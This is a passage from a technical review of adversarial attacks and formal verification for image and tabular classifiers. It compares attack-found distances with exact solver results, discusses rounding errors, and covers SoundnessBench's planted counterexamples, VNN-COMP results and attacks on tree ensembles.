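Marro and Lombardi gave the attacks a much better chance by running seven on each image and keeping the nearest counterexample that any of them found. They used PGD, the similar Basic Iterative Method, FGSM, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the Brendel–Bethge attack (which follows the boundary towards the clean input) and random noise. They then computed the exact ℓ∞ distance with MIPVerify, the solver built by Tjeng and colleagues.

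The researchers used about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained each of three small network designs in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training plus measures that make a network easier to verify.

On average, the pool's distances were 4.09% longer than the exact ones for digits and 2.21% longer for photographs. The difference was less than 1/255, one brightness level in an 8-bit image, for 80% of the digits and 98% of the photographs. A straight line fitted to the pool's distances and the exact ones had an average R² of 0.992 for digits and 0.997 for photographs, where 1 means a perfect fit. In the largest digit network, adversarial training raised the average overestimate from 1.5% to 2.5%.

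More computation hardly improved the estimates. A faster version of the pool cut PGD from 5,000 steps to 200 and took about eight hours on one desktop computer. Its overestimates were 4.65% for digits and 2.04% for photographs, so a shortage of steps doesn't explain the remaining error. The choice of attacks mattered more. Three of the seven attacks, the Basic Iterative Method, Brendel–Bethge and Carlini–Wagner, gave an R² of 0.988 on digits on their own, and dropping FGSM and random noise from the full pool made almost no difference.

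Marro and Lombardi know of only one similar earlier comparison. In 2017, Carlini, Katz and colleagues tested how close the Carlini–Wagner attack came to the true minimum perturbation on 90 MNIST digits, using a network with about 20,000 parameters.

### How a 4% error can produce many misses

A small error in distance can cause many wrong verdicts at a fixed radius, so an attack pool that overestimates distances by a few per cent can be consistent with a PGD run that misses up to 43% of vulnerable digits. If the pool always returned 1.04 times d*, it would fail for every d* between about 0.96ε and ε, because 1.04 times d* would fall outside the ball. All the misses would then have a slack below 4% of the radius, whatever the shape of the region of wrong answers.

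The number of misses depends on how many inputs are in that narrow band. Suppose 500 digits are vulnerable at ε = 0.1. The pool misses about 19 of them (4%) if their values of d* are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, but about 190 (38%) if the values are spread evenly between 0.09 and 0.1. Such clusters can occur. In one of Bosman and colleagues' networks, most values of d* for the digits lay within a few hundredths above the training radius. A tester who picked a radius just past that cluster would get far more misses than one who picked twice that radius.

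The same arithmetic applies to Tjeng and colleagues' results. If d* were spread evenly up to ε, PGD would need to overestimate distances by 12% to miss 11% of the vulnerable digits, and by 75% to miss 43%. So either the distances cluster near ε, or PGD was much less accurate than the pool of seven attacks. Both are plausible, since the networks were trained to push errors out to ε, and when a single attack does poorly on a digit, there is no other attack's result to use instead.

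A shallow miss can therefore happen without an isolated pocket. An attack may find the right region of wrong answers but stop slightly past its nearest point. If the tester's radius falls between the distances to those two points, the attack fails. The attack may also find a different region that is only slightly further away. Marro and Lombardi compare distances, not positions, so their averages don't distinguish these cases. However, they released the counterexamples from both the solver and the attacks as the UG100 data set, so someone could check which case applies.

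Averages can also hide a few large failures. If an attack finds the exact distance on 99 images and returns five times the true distance on the hundredth, its average overestimate is 4%. The high R² makes many failures of that size unlikely, but it can't rule out a few.

Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting for the overestimate. An attack that always overestimated by 10% would be as useful as an exact solver for measuring distance, because one could scale its answers down. Marro and Lombardi fitted lines meant to have only 1% of the true distances below them, then tested the lines on images they had not used for fitting. In 35 of 36 tests, between 0.9% and 1.3% of the distances were below the line on average, and in the remaining test 4.1% were. However, the fitting needs exact distances, and they warn that their results may not hold for other data or other defences. An existing correction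 would fail on a network trained to hide its nearest errors from attacks.

### What a gradient guarantees near the boundary

An exact solver can be used to measure an attack's error afterwards. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) tried to bound this error in advance for the ℓ2 norm. Their method computes the gradient at the clean input and follows it in a straight line until the class changes. The length of this line, t, is at least the minimum distortion d*, because the line ends on the boundary. They prove that, for any chosen ρ between √2 and 2, t is also at most ρ times d* if the clean input is close enough to the boundary. For such inputs, the attack therefore gives both a lower bound on d*, t/ρ, and an upper bound, t.

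How close is close enough depends on how fast the gradient turns. For ρ = 1.46, the choice that their analysis favours, the theorem covers inputs whose distance to the boundary is up to about

0.135 × (smallest length of the gradient) / (largest second derivative of the score),

with both quantities taken over a region around the boundary where the gradient never vanishes and every input has a single nearest boundary point. If the gradient's length is at least 1 and no second derivative exceeds 10, the distance is 0.0135. For a network with a steep, narrow pocket like those in the earlier examples, the second derivative is huge and the guaranteed distance is tiny.

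Under these conditions, the gradient is a better guide when d* is small. The theorem doesn't address slack or depth, so it doesn't conflict with Tjeng and colleagues' finding that misses increase near the edge of the ball. It also requires smooth scores, which ReLU networks don't have. Brau and colleagues argue that a smooth function can stand in for the network in practice, but a close approximation to a sharp crease has a very large second derivative, which shrinks the distance within which the theorem's guarantee holds.

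They could not compute the guaranteed distance for their trained networks, so they estimated it from test images. For ρ = 1.46, the estimate was 0.59 for MNIST digits, 0.08 for clothing images, 0.13 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.58 for traffic signs. They then ran four attacks, including PGD and DeepFool, to search for counterexamples closer than t/ρ. Within the estimated distances, the attacks found none for digits or traffic signs and only a few for clothing and CIFAR-10.

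This is weaker support than a comparison with an exact solver would be. The "ground truth" in these experiments is the shortest perturbation that any of three attacks found. If all three missed a nearer counterexample, the bound would appear to hold when it doesn't.

Comparing the three attacks shows how much a single one can overestimate the distance to the nearest counterexample. Over the digits within a distance of 2, DeepFool's average distance was 1.53, which is 30% longer than the 1.17 Brau and colleagues got by taking the shortest result for each digit. The true gap could be larger. A slow penalty method, which used around 30,000 evaluations of the network per digit, came within about 2% of the combined result. The choice of attack can therefore change the estimate by more than the few per cent by which a good pool of attacks overshoots.

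### The networks that solvers can handle

Exact comparisons cover only a narrow range of networks. Marro and Lombardi's networks have between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and the best of them classifies only 56% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested has over 107,000 hidden units, but it classifies only 27% of photographs correctly even without an attack.

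Researchers also choose networks on which a solver can finish. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for designs and training settings that balanced accuracy against ease of solving. Some of their training deliberately reduces the number of units that can switch within the ball. This leaves fewer bends in the margin, and gradients work best when the margin has few bends. Attacks may therefore miss the fewest counterexamples on the networks that are easiest to solve.

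Unsolved cases could bias the comparison in the same direction. Marro and Lombardi left out results for which MIPVerify could not prove that it had found the minimum. These made up an average of 12% of results for digits and 16% for photographs, and 44% for one photograph network. To speed up the solver, they limited its search to the distance found by the pool, with some allowance. This doesn't change the answer when the solver finishes, but a limit far above d* leaves more space to search, so images on which the pool did badly were probably more likely to be left out.

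By contrast, the weak PGD in Tjeng and colleagues' tests makes gradient attacks look worse than they are. The miss rate of a well-tuned attack on a large modern network could be higher or lower than either comparison suggests.

### When rounding decides the answer

Rounding doesn't change a solver's answer for most inputs, but it can determine whether a counterexample exists when the violation's margin is very close to zero.

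Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples where the exact solver MIPVerify had declared that there were none. They adjusted the brightness of images until the solver could only just prove them safe, then searched the ball around each image for inputs that real software would misclassify. They tested 32 digits and 32 photographs with five standard ways of computing a convolution, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. The convolution method with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

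Their search started from the input with the lowest margin that the solver could find. It always succeeded when the computed margin there was below 0.00000083, and the largest margin at which it succeeded was 0.00032. The planted counterexamples in one of Zhou and colleagues' networks have a mean depth of 0.00026, but that is a distance in input space, so how it compares with rounding error in the scores depends on how steeply the margin falls. If the margin falls by 1 per unit of distance, a counterexample that deep has a margin of about −0.00026, and rounding sometimes reversed margins of that size. If it falls by 100 per unit, the margin is about −0.026, which is too far below zero for such rounding to matter.

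Rounding can also create violations that no gradient attack should be expected to find. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) studied certified radii, the distances within which a program guarantees that the predicted class can't change. Even for a linear classifier, where the distance to the boundary has an exact formula, rounding can make the computed radius slightly too large, so counterexamples may exist between the true distance and the computed one. They found counterexamples for more than half of the random linear classifiers they tested when they also computed the perturbation's length with ordinary rounding.

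Jin and colleagues report that PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack can't find counterexamples that are inside the certified radius only at, say, the 13th decimal place. Rounding errors don't follow the gradient, so Jin and colleagues' method uses gradients to get near the boundary and then samples neighbouring numbers at random. Here the gradient attacks fail because the counterexamples are extremely shallow. But Zhou and colleagues' planted counterexamples have a depth over a billion times greater than 10⁻¹³, so shallowness this extreme can't explain why attacks miss them.

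VNN-COMP's output tolerance of 0.0001 is a practical way to deal with rounding, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed distance from the decision boundary. If the original loan classifier's scores were 10,000 times smaller, the clean applicant would be within the tolerance despite being 0.10 from the boundary.

Exact solvers also have tolerances. Marro and Lombardi accepted a distance as exact if the solver's upper and lower bounds agreed to within about 0.00001. That is precise enough to measure a 4% overestimate, but detecting that a ball extends only 0.000001 past the boundary would require a smaller tolerance.

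Shrinking the certified radius slightly doesn't reliably solve the problem. Jia and Rinard warn that a proof for a radius of 0.1 doesn't guarantee safety at 0.09999, because the effect of rounding depends on the network. Jin and colleagues found cases where even subtracting 0.1 from the radius was not enough. Both teams recommend that verifiers calculate with bounds that allow for every rounding error. Jia and Rinard also suggest using networks whose weights and activations take only a limited set of values, so that rounding can't change the result. A simpler test for a single suspected counterexample is to run it through the software that will use the network.

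## Networks trained to contain known counterexamples

An exact solver can settle whether a network has a counterexample only if it finishes running on that network. Another way to be certain that one exists is to train the network to contain it. Tjeng and colleagues suggested this approach, and Zhou and colleagues later used it for SoundnessBench, which they designed to test verifiers, not attacks.

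A verifier is sound if every proof it reports is correct. This is hard to check when one verifier reports a proof, no other can reproduce it and nobody can find a counterexample. At VNN-COMP 2023, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for an entire set of problems on vision transformers, a type of image network. No other entrant could refute any of them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. The same doubt applies to the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report, in which a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems in a vision-transformer set, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT's proofs may be right, but the contest results can't confirm this. Planting a counterexample in the network removes the doubt, because any claimed proof for that problem must be wrong.

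### Planting a counterexample and hiding it

For each network, Zhou and colleagues start with 20 synthetic inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers each. They plant counterexamples for only ten of them, so that developers can't assume that every proof is wrong. To plant one, they move every number in the input up or down at random by between 98% and 100% of ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5, and give the resulting point the wrong label.

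Training then minimises the sum of two losses. The first applies only to the planted points. If m is the margin at a planted point, its loss is

max(0, m + λ), with λ = 0.01.

The loss is 0.51 for a planted point with a margin of 0.5, 0.006 for one with a margin of −0.004, and zero for any with a margin of −0.01 or below. Training therefore pushes each planted point over the boundary until the wrong class leads by 0.01.

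The second loss comes from adversarial training on all 20 inputs. In each of 5,000 passes through the data, PGD attacks every input with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps. Training didn't converge at first, because correcting the newest error often brought back older ones. Zhou and colleagues fixed this by keeping the last 300 perturbations for each input and training on all of them together.

The two losses conflict whenever PGD reaches a planted point during training, because one trains the network to give the wrong label there and the other trains it to give the right one. The network can keep both losses low only if PGD ends up somewhere else. Neither loss has a term for the planted point's depth, so training could keep PGD away by shrinking the region of wrong answers, turning the gradients away from it, or both.

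After training, Zhou and colleagues attack each ball again with AutoAttack and with PGD, this time using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. They discard a planted point if either attack finds any counterexample in its ball, even a different one. They keep 206 of the 260 planted points in 26 networks. The networks include convolutional and fully connected designs as well as vision transformers, and 22 of them retain at least seven of their ten points.

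Survival depends on the radius. When Zhou and colleagues trained five designs without pooling layers at both radii, 75 of 80 planted points survived with ε = 0.5, but only 62 of 80 with ε = 0.2. The cap was 0.01 at both radii, so it can't explain the difference. A smaller ball may leave the network less room to change its answer between the clean input and the planted point. Chance also plays a part. When they trained one pooling network five times with different random seeds, the number of surviving points ranged from 4 to 10.

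### How shallow the planted points are

Zhou and colleagues also used PGD to measure depth by searching for a correctly classified input close to each planted point. The mean depth was about 0.05% of ε (0.00026) in a convolutional network with ε = 0.5, and about 0.4% of ε (0.00073) in a vision transformer with ε = 0.2. These figures are upper bounds because PGD may not have found the nearest correct input.

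The depth depends on how steeply the margin changes, as well as on the cap on the loss. For a planted point with a margin of −0.01 to be only 0.00026 deep, the margin around it must rise by about 38 per unit of distance. That slope may exist only near the planted points, or it may continue steadily across the whole ball, in which case it would lead PGD to them.

Rounding does not plausibly explain why the attacks fail. If training reaches its target, the margin at a planted point is about −0.01, which is in magnitude about 30 times the largest margin that Jia and Rinard's search could reverse.

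Long steps could explain some misses, although the budget allowed steps that were short enough unless the true depth is well below the measured one. Around a point with a depth of 0.00026, the network gives wrong answers out to at least that distance in every direction, so a straight path through the point crosses a stretch of wrong answers at least 0.0005 long. The ball with ε = 0.5 is 1 unit wide, so 5,000 steps of 0.0002 would cross it without jumping over such a stretch.

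The planted points' position may also have made them harder to find. PGD's runs often end exactly at a corner of the ball, but each coordinate of a planted point can fall short of the nearby corner by up to 2% of ε. With ε = 0.5 and 25 shortfalls drawn uniformly from that range, the largest is typically about 0.0096, or 37 times the measured depth. An attack could move all 25 coordinates in the correct direction and reach the corner, and the network could still answer correctly there, unless the region of wrong answers is much longer in that direction than it is deep.

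### What changes when the cap or the window changes

Zhou and colleagues tested both parts of their method on a design with one convolutional layer, with five random seeds per setting. The table gives the average number of planted points, out of ten, that stay hidden. The window is the number of past perturbations kept for each input.

| ε | Numbers per input | No cap, window 300 | Cap, window 300 | Cap, window 100 | Cap, window 10 | Cap, window 1 |
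|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 0 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |

Few planted points stay hidden when training doesn't cap the wrong class's lead. At first sight, this supports the idea that a counterexample is hidden by its nearness to the decision boundary. Ordinary cross-entropy has no cap, so it keeps increasing the lead, which should make the violation deeper. If the margin kept rising at 38 per unit of distance, a planted point with a margin of −1 would be about 0.026 deep, or 100 times the measured depth.

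However, removing the cap also changes the training. At a margin of −0.01, the capped loss has zero gradient, while the cross-entropy gradient is still about half its maximum, so cross-entropy keeps working against adversarial training, which updates the same weights. Zhou and colleagues report that a large lead for the wrong class makes adversarial training difficult. If adversarial training goes badly, the ball may contain ordinary errors that PGD can find, and the filter discards a planted point even when PGD has found a different counterexample. The low counts without the cap could therefore come from deeper planted points, from other errors in the ball, or from both.

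The window results show that a barely negative margin is not enough to hide a counterexample. All four window sizes use the same capped loss, so the target margin at the planted points is always −0.01. Yet no point stays hidden with a window of 1 or 10, while most do with a window of 300. The depths could still differ, because a longer window makes the network fit more correct answers, possibly including some very close to the planted point. Without depths for each window size, we can't tell whether the longer window hides points by making them shallower or by correcting the places where PGD ends.

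### Selecting the survivors

The points in SoundnessBench may also be hard to find because of the filter, which keeps only points that the attacks missed, whatever their depth. Suppose PGD reaches each planted point from 0.1% of random starts. A thousand restarts would then miss about 37% of the points by chance, so about 96 of the 260 would pass the filter. Another thousand restarts would find about 60 of those 96. The failure of 1,000 restarts on each surviving point is therefore weak evidence about that point, because the benchmark kept only points on which those restarts failed.

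Something like this may have happened in one network with a pooling layer. Zhou and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on it with five random seeds and found counterexamples for 56% to 67% of the instances. They attribute the variation to the random starts of the verifier's PGD attack. This suggests that PGD can find some of the supposedly hidden points from new starts. But the percentages correspond to nine instances, and their main results list only one surviving point for that network, so some of the nine may not have passed the filter.

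Training, rather than selection by the filter, made nearly all of the hidden points hard to find. If PGD had the same chance of reaching every planted point, a survival rate of 79% would put that chance at about 0.02% per start, so PGD would rarely find even the points that the filter removed. All ten planted points survived in both vision transformers with ε = 0.2, so the filter had no effect on the depth of 0.00073. It removed at most two of ten points from any convolutional network with ε = 0.5.

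The depth measurements also lack a comparison. Zhou and colleagues measured depth in networks with few or no easily found points, and they give no depths for the discarded points in other networks. If the discarded points were equally shallow, depth would not explain why attacks miss some points and find others.

Zhou and colleagues contrast their approach with *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), in which Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini also planted adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to expose weak attacks, and defences that look strong only because they were poorly tested. A competent attack therefore had to be able to find the planted example, so that a failure would show the attack was weak, and they didn't design their examples to stay hidden from strong attacks. Measuring depth in both kinds of network would provide the comparison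 that SoundnessBench lacks, although differences in training would still make the result hard to interpret.

### Experiments that would separate nearness from training

SoundnessBench allows a better comparison. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers and ε = 0.2, four planted points survived and six did not, though all ten had the same training and the same cap. One could measure the depth of each point, run several thousand fresh PGD starts in each ball and record how often a run ends at the planted point, ignoring any other counterexamples. If nearness is the reason, the shallowest points should have the lowest success rates. Ten points are too few for a firm conclusion, but other networks that also lost some of their points could add more.

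Another test would change the depth without retraining. These classifiers have two classes, so adding a constant to the wrong class's score lowers the margin by the same amount everywhere and leaves the direction of every gradient unchanged. PGD therefore follows the same paths from the same starting points. Suppose the lowest margin on any of those paths is 0.8, and we add 0.5 to the wrong class's score. The margin at the planted point falls from −0.01 to −0.51, and if the margin around it keeps rising at 38 per unit of distance, its depth grows from about 0.0003 to 0.013. The lowest margin PGD reaches falls from 0.8 to 0.3, which is still positive, so the attack still fails.

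The lowest margin PGD reached in each ball would therefore be informative. If it is 0.8, the planted violation could be about 50 times as deep without any of those runs succeeding, so nearness to the decision boundary would be a poor explanation for the failures. If it is 0.003, a tiny shift would turn a failure into a success, either at the planted point or at another point where the margin is almost zero.

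Neither test shows how far the influence of a planted point extends. To measure that, one could start PGD at increasing distances from the point, for example 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and record where it stops returning to the point. In a network with ε = 0.5, success from 0.1 away would mean that the gradients lead to the point from a large part of its surroundings. If PGD failed even from 0.001 away, that would mean the gradients lead elsewhere almost immediately outside the region of wrong answers. One could also test the same planted point with its coordinates moved to an exact corner, though this would require new training.

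### What the verifiers found

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per instance. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, use branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller ones until it proves them all or finds a counterexample. Both can split either the range of the inputs or the range of the values inside the network, and Zhou and colleagues tested both.

The verifiers found very few of the planted counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues report percentages averaged over the networks of each design, but these averages can be misleading because some networks have only one surviving point. For example, α,β-CROWN's highest rate, 65% on the sigmoid networks, works out to 4 of 11 points. Converting the other averages the same way gives 7 of 206 points for α,β-CROWN when it divides inputs and 10 when it divides internal values. The corresponding totals for NeuralSAT are 10 and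 6. A third verifier, PyRAT, found none.

These failures differ from PGD's because a branch-and-bound verifier doesn't depend on gradients leading to the planted point. In these cases, the verifier either ran out of time or reported an incorrect proof.

Wrong proofs exposed bugs in three verifiers. On one pooling network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both claimed proofs for all nine when they divided internal values. When they divided inputs, α,β-CROWN claimed six and NeuralSAT claimed three. Both tools rely on the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that the windows in a pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps, and computed wrong bounds without a warning when they did. The library's developers used the planted counterexamples to find and fix the error.

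The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, missed all ten hidden counterexamples in one network with tanh activations and 19 of 20 in the vision transformers, each time reporting a proof that none existed. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, but the cause is unknown. The 2024 version produced no false proofs on the tanh networks and can't run the vision transformers.

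The absence of false proofs elsewhere is weaker evidence of soundness than it may seem, because a verifier that times out can't produce a false proof. On the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN proved none of the regular instances either. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately inserted bugs, one of which shrinks the ball and the computed ranges inside the network by a chosen fraction. Since every planted point lies at 98% of ε or more, a reduction of just over 2% is enough to exclude it from the ball. Yet neither verifier produced a false proof until the reduction reached at least 26%, and in one network it took about 50%, so these tests would miss a milder bug of this kind.

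The number of hidden counterexamples is also somewhat uncertain because some regular instances remain unproved. In the designs with three convolutional layers, no verifier proved more than 20% of the regular instances. Attacks found no counterexamples in the rest, but they also missed the planted ones, so some regular instances may contain unplanted counterexamples.

### The benchmark in later competitions

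SoundnessBench has since become part of the annual verification contest. In the set used for *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), every instance had a counterexample, so a claimed proof pointed to a bug. The 2026 set mixes instances with and without counterexamples, and consists of 60 instances on two new networks, one a plain feedforward network and the other a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. The tools had about 150 seconds per instance on average. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

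| Tool | Counterexamples found | Proofs | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| N2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples only with PGD, found none of the at least 45 planted in these networks. This failure is unusual for its PGD search, which found all 662 counterexamples that any tool found on a set of sentence classifiers and all 33 on a set of CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers. Those two comparisons count only counterexamples that some tool found, though, so they can't show how many remain hidden in ordinary networks.

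Two tools found most of the counterexamples that PGD missed. This is a large change from Zhou and colleagues' own tests, in which α,β-CROWN found no more than 10 of 206. The networks, software and time limit all differ, so the improvement can't be credited to better search alone. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed the benchmark and knows how it works. Vibecheck's 39 counterexamples are more convincing in this respect because the tool comes from a separate team at Stony Brook University. N2v's 14 are harder to interpret because it uses both PGD and an analysis of the network's possible outputs, and its total isn't broken down by method.

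Wrong results are also harder to identify with certainty than in Zhou and colleagues' tests, because the contest doesn't use planted counterexamples as the official answers. When tools disagree, it accepts a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unpenalized if every tool misses the counterexample. Five tools produced the same number of proofs, which makes a shared error unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Ladner and colleagues plan to consider using known answers in future contests.

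### Counterexamples with no depth at all

Another set in the same contest directly tests whether shallowness alone defeats PGD. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built its networks by hand from logical formulas, so the correct verdicts are known without any training or attack. Each formula has between 2 and 100 true-or-false variables, and each variable becomes an input that can take any value from 0 to 1. The network has two outputs: the first reaches 1 when the formula is true, and the second is positive whenever any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A violation requires the first output to be at least 1 and the second to be zero or below.

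Every counterexample is therefore an isolated corner of the cube. If one input moves from 1 to 0.999, the point is no longer a counterexample, so the depth is zero apart from what the contest's output tolerance of 0.0001 allows. SuperSimple still returned valid counterexamples for 34 of the 50 formulas that have one, so a small depth alone is not enough to hide a counterexample from PGD.

The projection probably explains this success. It sets any input that leaves the permitted range to exactly 1 or 0, the only values that a counterexample can have. The planted points in SoundnessBench are near the corners but not on them, so the projection does not help PGD find them. Formulas with few variables also have few corners to try. SuperSimple's PGD was far from reliable, since SuperSimple received penalties on 14 instances in this set, but it found counterexamples with practically no depth in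 most of these networks and none in the networks trained to hide them.

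## Evidence from tabular classifiers

In Manino's hand-built networks, only inputs of exactly 0 or 1 could be counterexamples. Ordinary classifiers for tabular data have similarly restricted inputs. A row might hold an income, a number of open accounts, a housing category and an age, and many small changes to these values produce a row that could not exist. Some of Zhou and colleagues' planted networks have only 10 inputs, about as many as a small table has columns, but every point in their perturbation balls is a valid input.

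*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of constraint. An attacker can't change some columns, such as the 19 that the lender controls in a loan data set. Other columns have a minimum and a maximum. Some accept only whole numbers or one of a few categories. Rules can also link columns, so that in a data set of web addresses, for example, the host name can't be longer than the whole address. A counterexample must therefore satisfy every constraint, as well as lie inside the ball and receive the wrong label.

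### How scaling and rounding move the nearest violation

Take a linear loan classifier with four columns, and an applicant who will repay. The margin is

0.02 · income − 0.1 · accounts + 0.4 · owner + 0.005 · age − 1.15,

where income is in thousands of dollars, accounts is the number of open credit accounts, and owner is 1 for a homeowner and 0 for a tenant. The applicant earns 50, has 2 accounts, owns a home and is 40 years old, which gives a margin of 0.25. Age is fixed. For now, let the attack change only income and accounts.

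Dollars and accounts have no common unit, so a distance needs a scale for each. Min–max scaling divides each column by its range, say 500 for income (because of a few very high earners) and 20 for accounts. Standardisation divides by the standard deviation, say 20 for income and 5 for accounts. Under ℓ2, the two methods give different nearest points:

| Scaling | Nearest boundary point | Distance | Nearest valid violation | Distance |
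|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | income 37.98, accounts 2.10 | 0.0245 | income 37.5, accounts 2 | 0.0250 |
| Standardised | income 45.12, accounts 3.52 | 0.390 | income 47.5, accounts 4 | 0.419 |

For the same classifier, the nearest valid counterexample under min–max scaling is an applicant who has lost a quarter of their income, while under standardisation it is one who has lost 5% of their income and opened two accounts. A distance to the decision boundary therefore means little for tabular data unless we know the scaling.

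Rounding matters most for shallow violations. Suppose an attack with min–max scaling stops at an income of 37.9 and 2.10 accounts, where the margin is −0.002 and the depth is about 0.0002. Rounding to 2 accounts raises the margin to 0.008, which makes the classifier correct again. Rounding can also lower the margin. For example, rounding 3.52 accounts up to 4 turns a tie into a margin of −0.048. Since rounding the accounts moves the margin by at most 0.05, any violation with a margin below −0.05 survives rounding. More whole-number columns would lower this threshold.

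The whole-number rule can also leave a ball without any valid counterexample. With standardisation and a radius of 0.40, the ball extends 0.01 past the boundary, but the nearest valid counterexample is 0.419 from the centre.

Categories cause a different problem because classifiers usually store them as one column per option, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that changing the category then moves the input a large, fixed ℓ2 distance, while a numerical change can fool the classifier at a much smaller distance. The fixed distance is √2, or about 1.41. Becoming a tenant would lower our applicant's margin to −0.15, but with this encoding and min–max scaling, that change is more than 50 times as large as losing a quarter of their income.

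### Tree ensembles, where the gradient is zero

Many tabular classifiers are decision trees. A tree compares one column at a time with a threshold and gives a fixed score at each end point, or leaf. An ensemble adds up the scores of many trees. The total is constant within each box of inputs that reach the same leaves, and it jumps at the edges of the box, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The decision boundary consists of flat faces, each at right angles to one column's axis.

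Two trees are enough to show how this affects an attack. The applicant from the earlier example has an income and savings of (0.50, 0.50), both on a scale from 0 to 1. One tree gives 0.3 if income is above 0.40 and −0.2 otherwise. The other gives 0.3 if savings are above 0.45, −0.2 if they are above 0.20 but no more than 0.45, and −0.5 if they are 0.20 or less. The margin is the sum of the two trees' outputs.

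| Income | Savings | Margin | ℓ∞ distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.40 | above 0.45 | 0.6 | 0 |
| above 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 or less | above 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 or less | 0.20 to 0.45 | −0.4 | 0.10 |
| above 0.40 | 0.20 or less | −0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 or less | 0.20 or less | −0.7 | 0.30 |

The distance from an applicant to a box is the largest amount by which any column's value falls outside the box's interval for that column. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this distance to find the exact d* for a single tree by checking each leaf once. For an ensemble, we have to check combinations of leaves. Here the nearest wrong box is 0.10 away, so d* is 0.10.

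With ε = 0.15, the model misclassifies 5.6% of the ball. The gradient is zero, so PGD never moves from its random start and succeeds only if that point is already misclassified. The basin of attraction is therefore the misclassified region itself, whereas for the linear network with 25 inputs it was the whole ball, however small that region was. For trees, PGD's chance of success from one random start equals the fraction of the ball that is misclassified. If ten columns all had to fall below thresholds like the one for income, about one random start in 60 million would succeed.

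In a tree ensemble, the slack still limits the depth of a violation, but it no longer limits the margin. For example, at an income of 0.40 and savings of 0.45, the margin is −0.4, even though a tiny increase in either value makes the answer correct.

Attacks on trees usually start at a misclassified point and move closer to the clean input while the answer stays wrong. From (0.50, 0.10), such an attack raises savings to 0.20 and gets stuck at a distance of 0.30, three times d*. Raising savings further makes the answer correct, and lowering income doesn't reduce the distance. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, propose LT-Attack, which changes the leaf of one tree at a time, so it can jump across a whole box. It would get stuck at the same point, because both trees have to change leaves at once. From (0.20, 0.10), however, changing one leaf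 reaches the nearest wrong box. Zhang and colleagues use 20 random starts for each input.

### Exact distances for trees

Checking every combination of leaves quickly becomes impractical. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that finding an input with a positive total score is NP-complete, even with no limit on its distance from the original input. They turn each clause of a logical formula into a tree that contributes 1 if the clause is true and a large negative number if it is false, so the total is positive only when the whole formula is true.

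For real ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues find d* by mixed-integer programming, as Tjeng and colleagues did for neural networks. The program can include rules, such as requiring exactly one category to apply. An input often has to go strictly past a threshold, and then there is no nearest violation because another always lies closer to the threshold. Kantchelian and colleagues add 0.0001 to get past it, so the counterexample they return has almost no depth, even if the box behind it is huge.

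Zhang and colleagues compared this exact method with several attacks on gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The table gives the average ℓ∞ distances for their tabular data sets, with columns scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Data set | Columns | Exact d* | LT-Attack | Cube | SignOPT | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.258 | 0.256 |
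| Diabetes | 8 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| ijcnn | 22 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Web spam | 254 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 28 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

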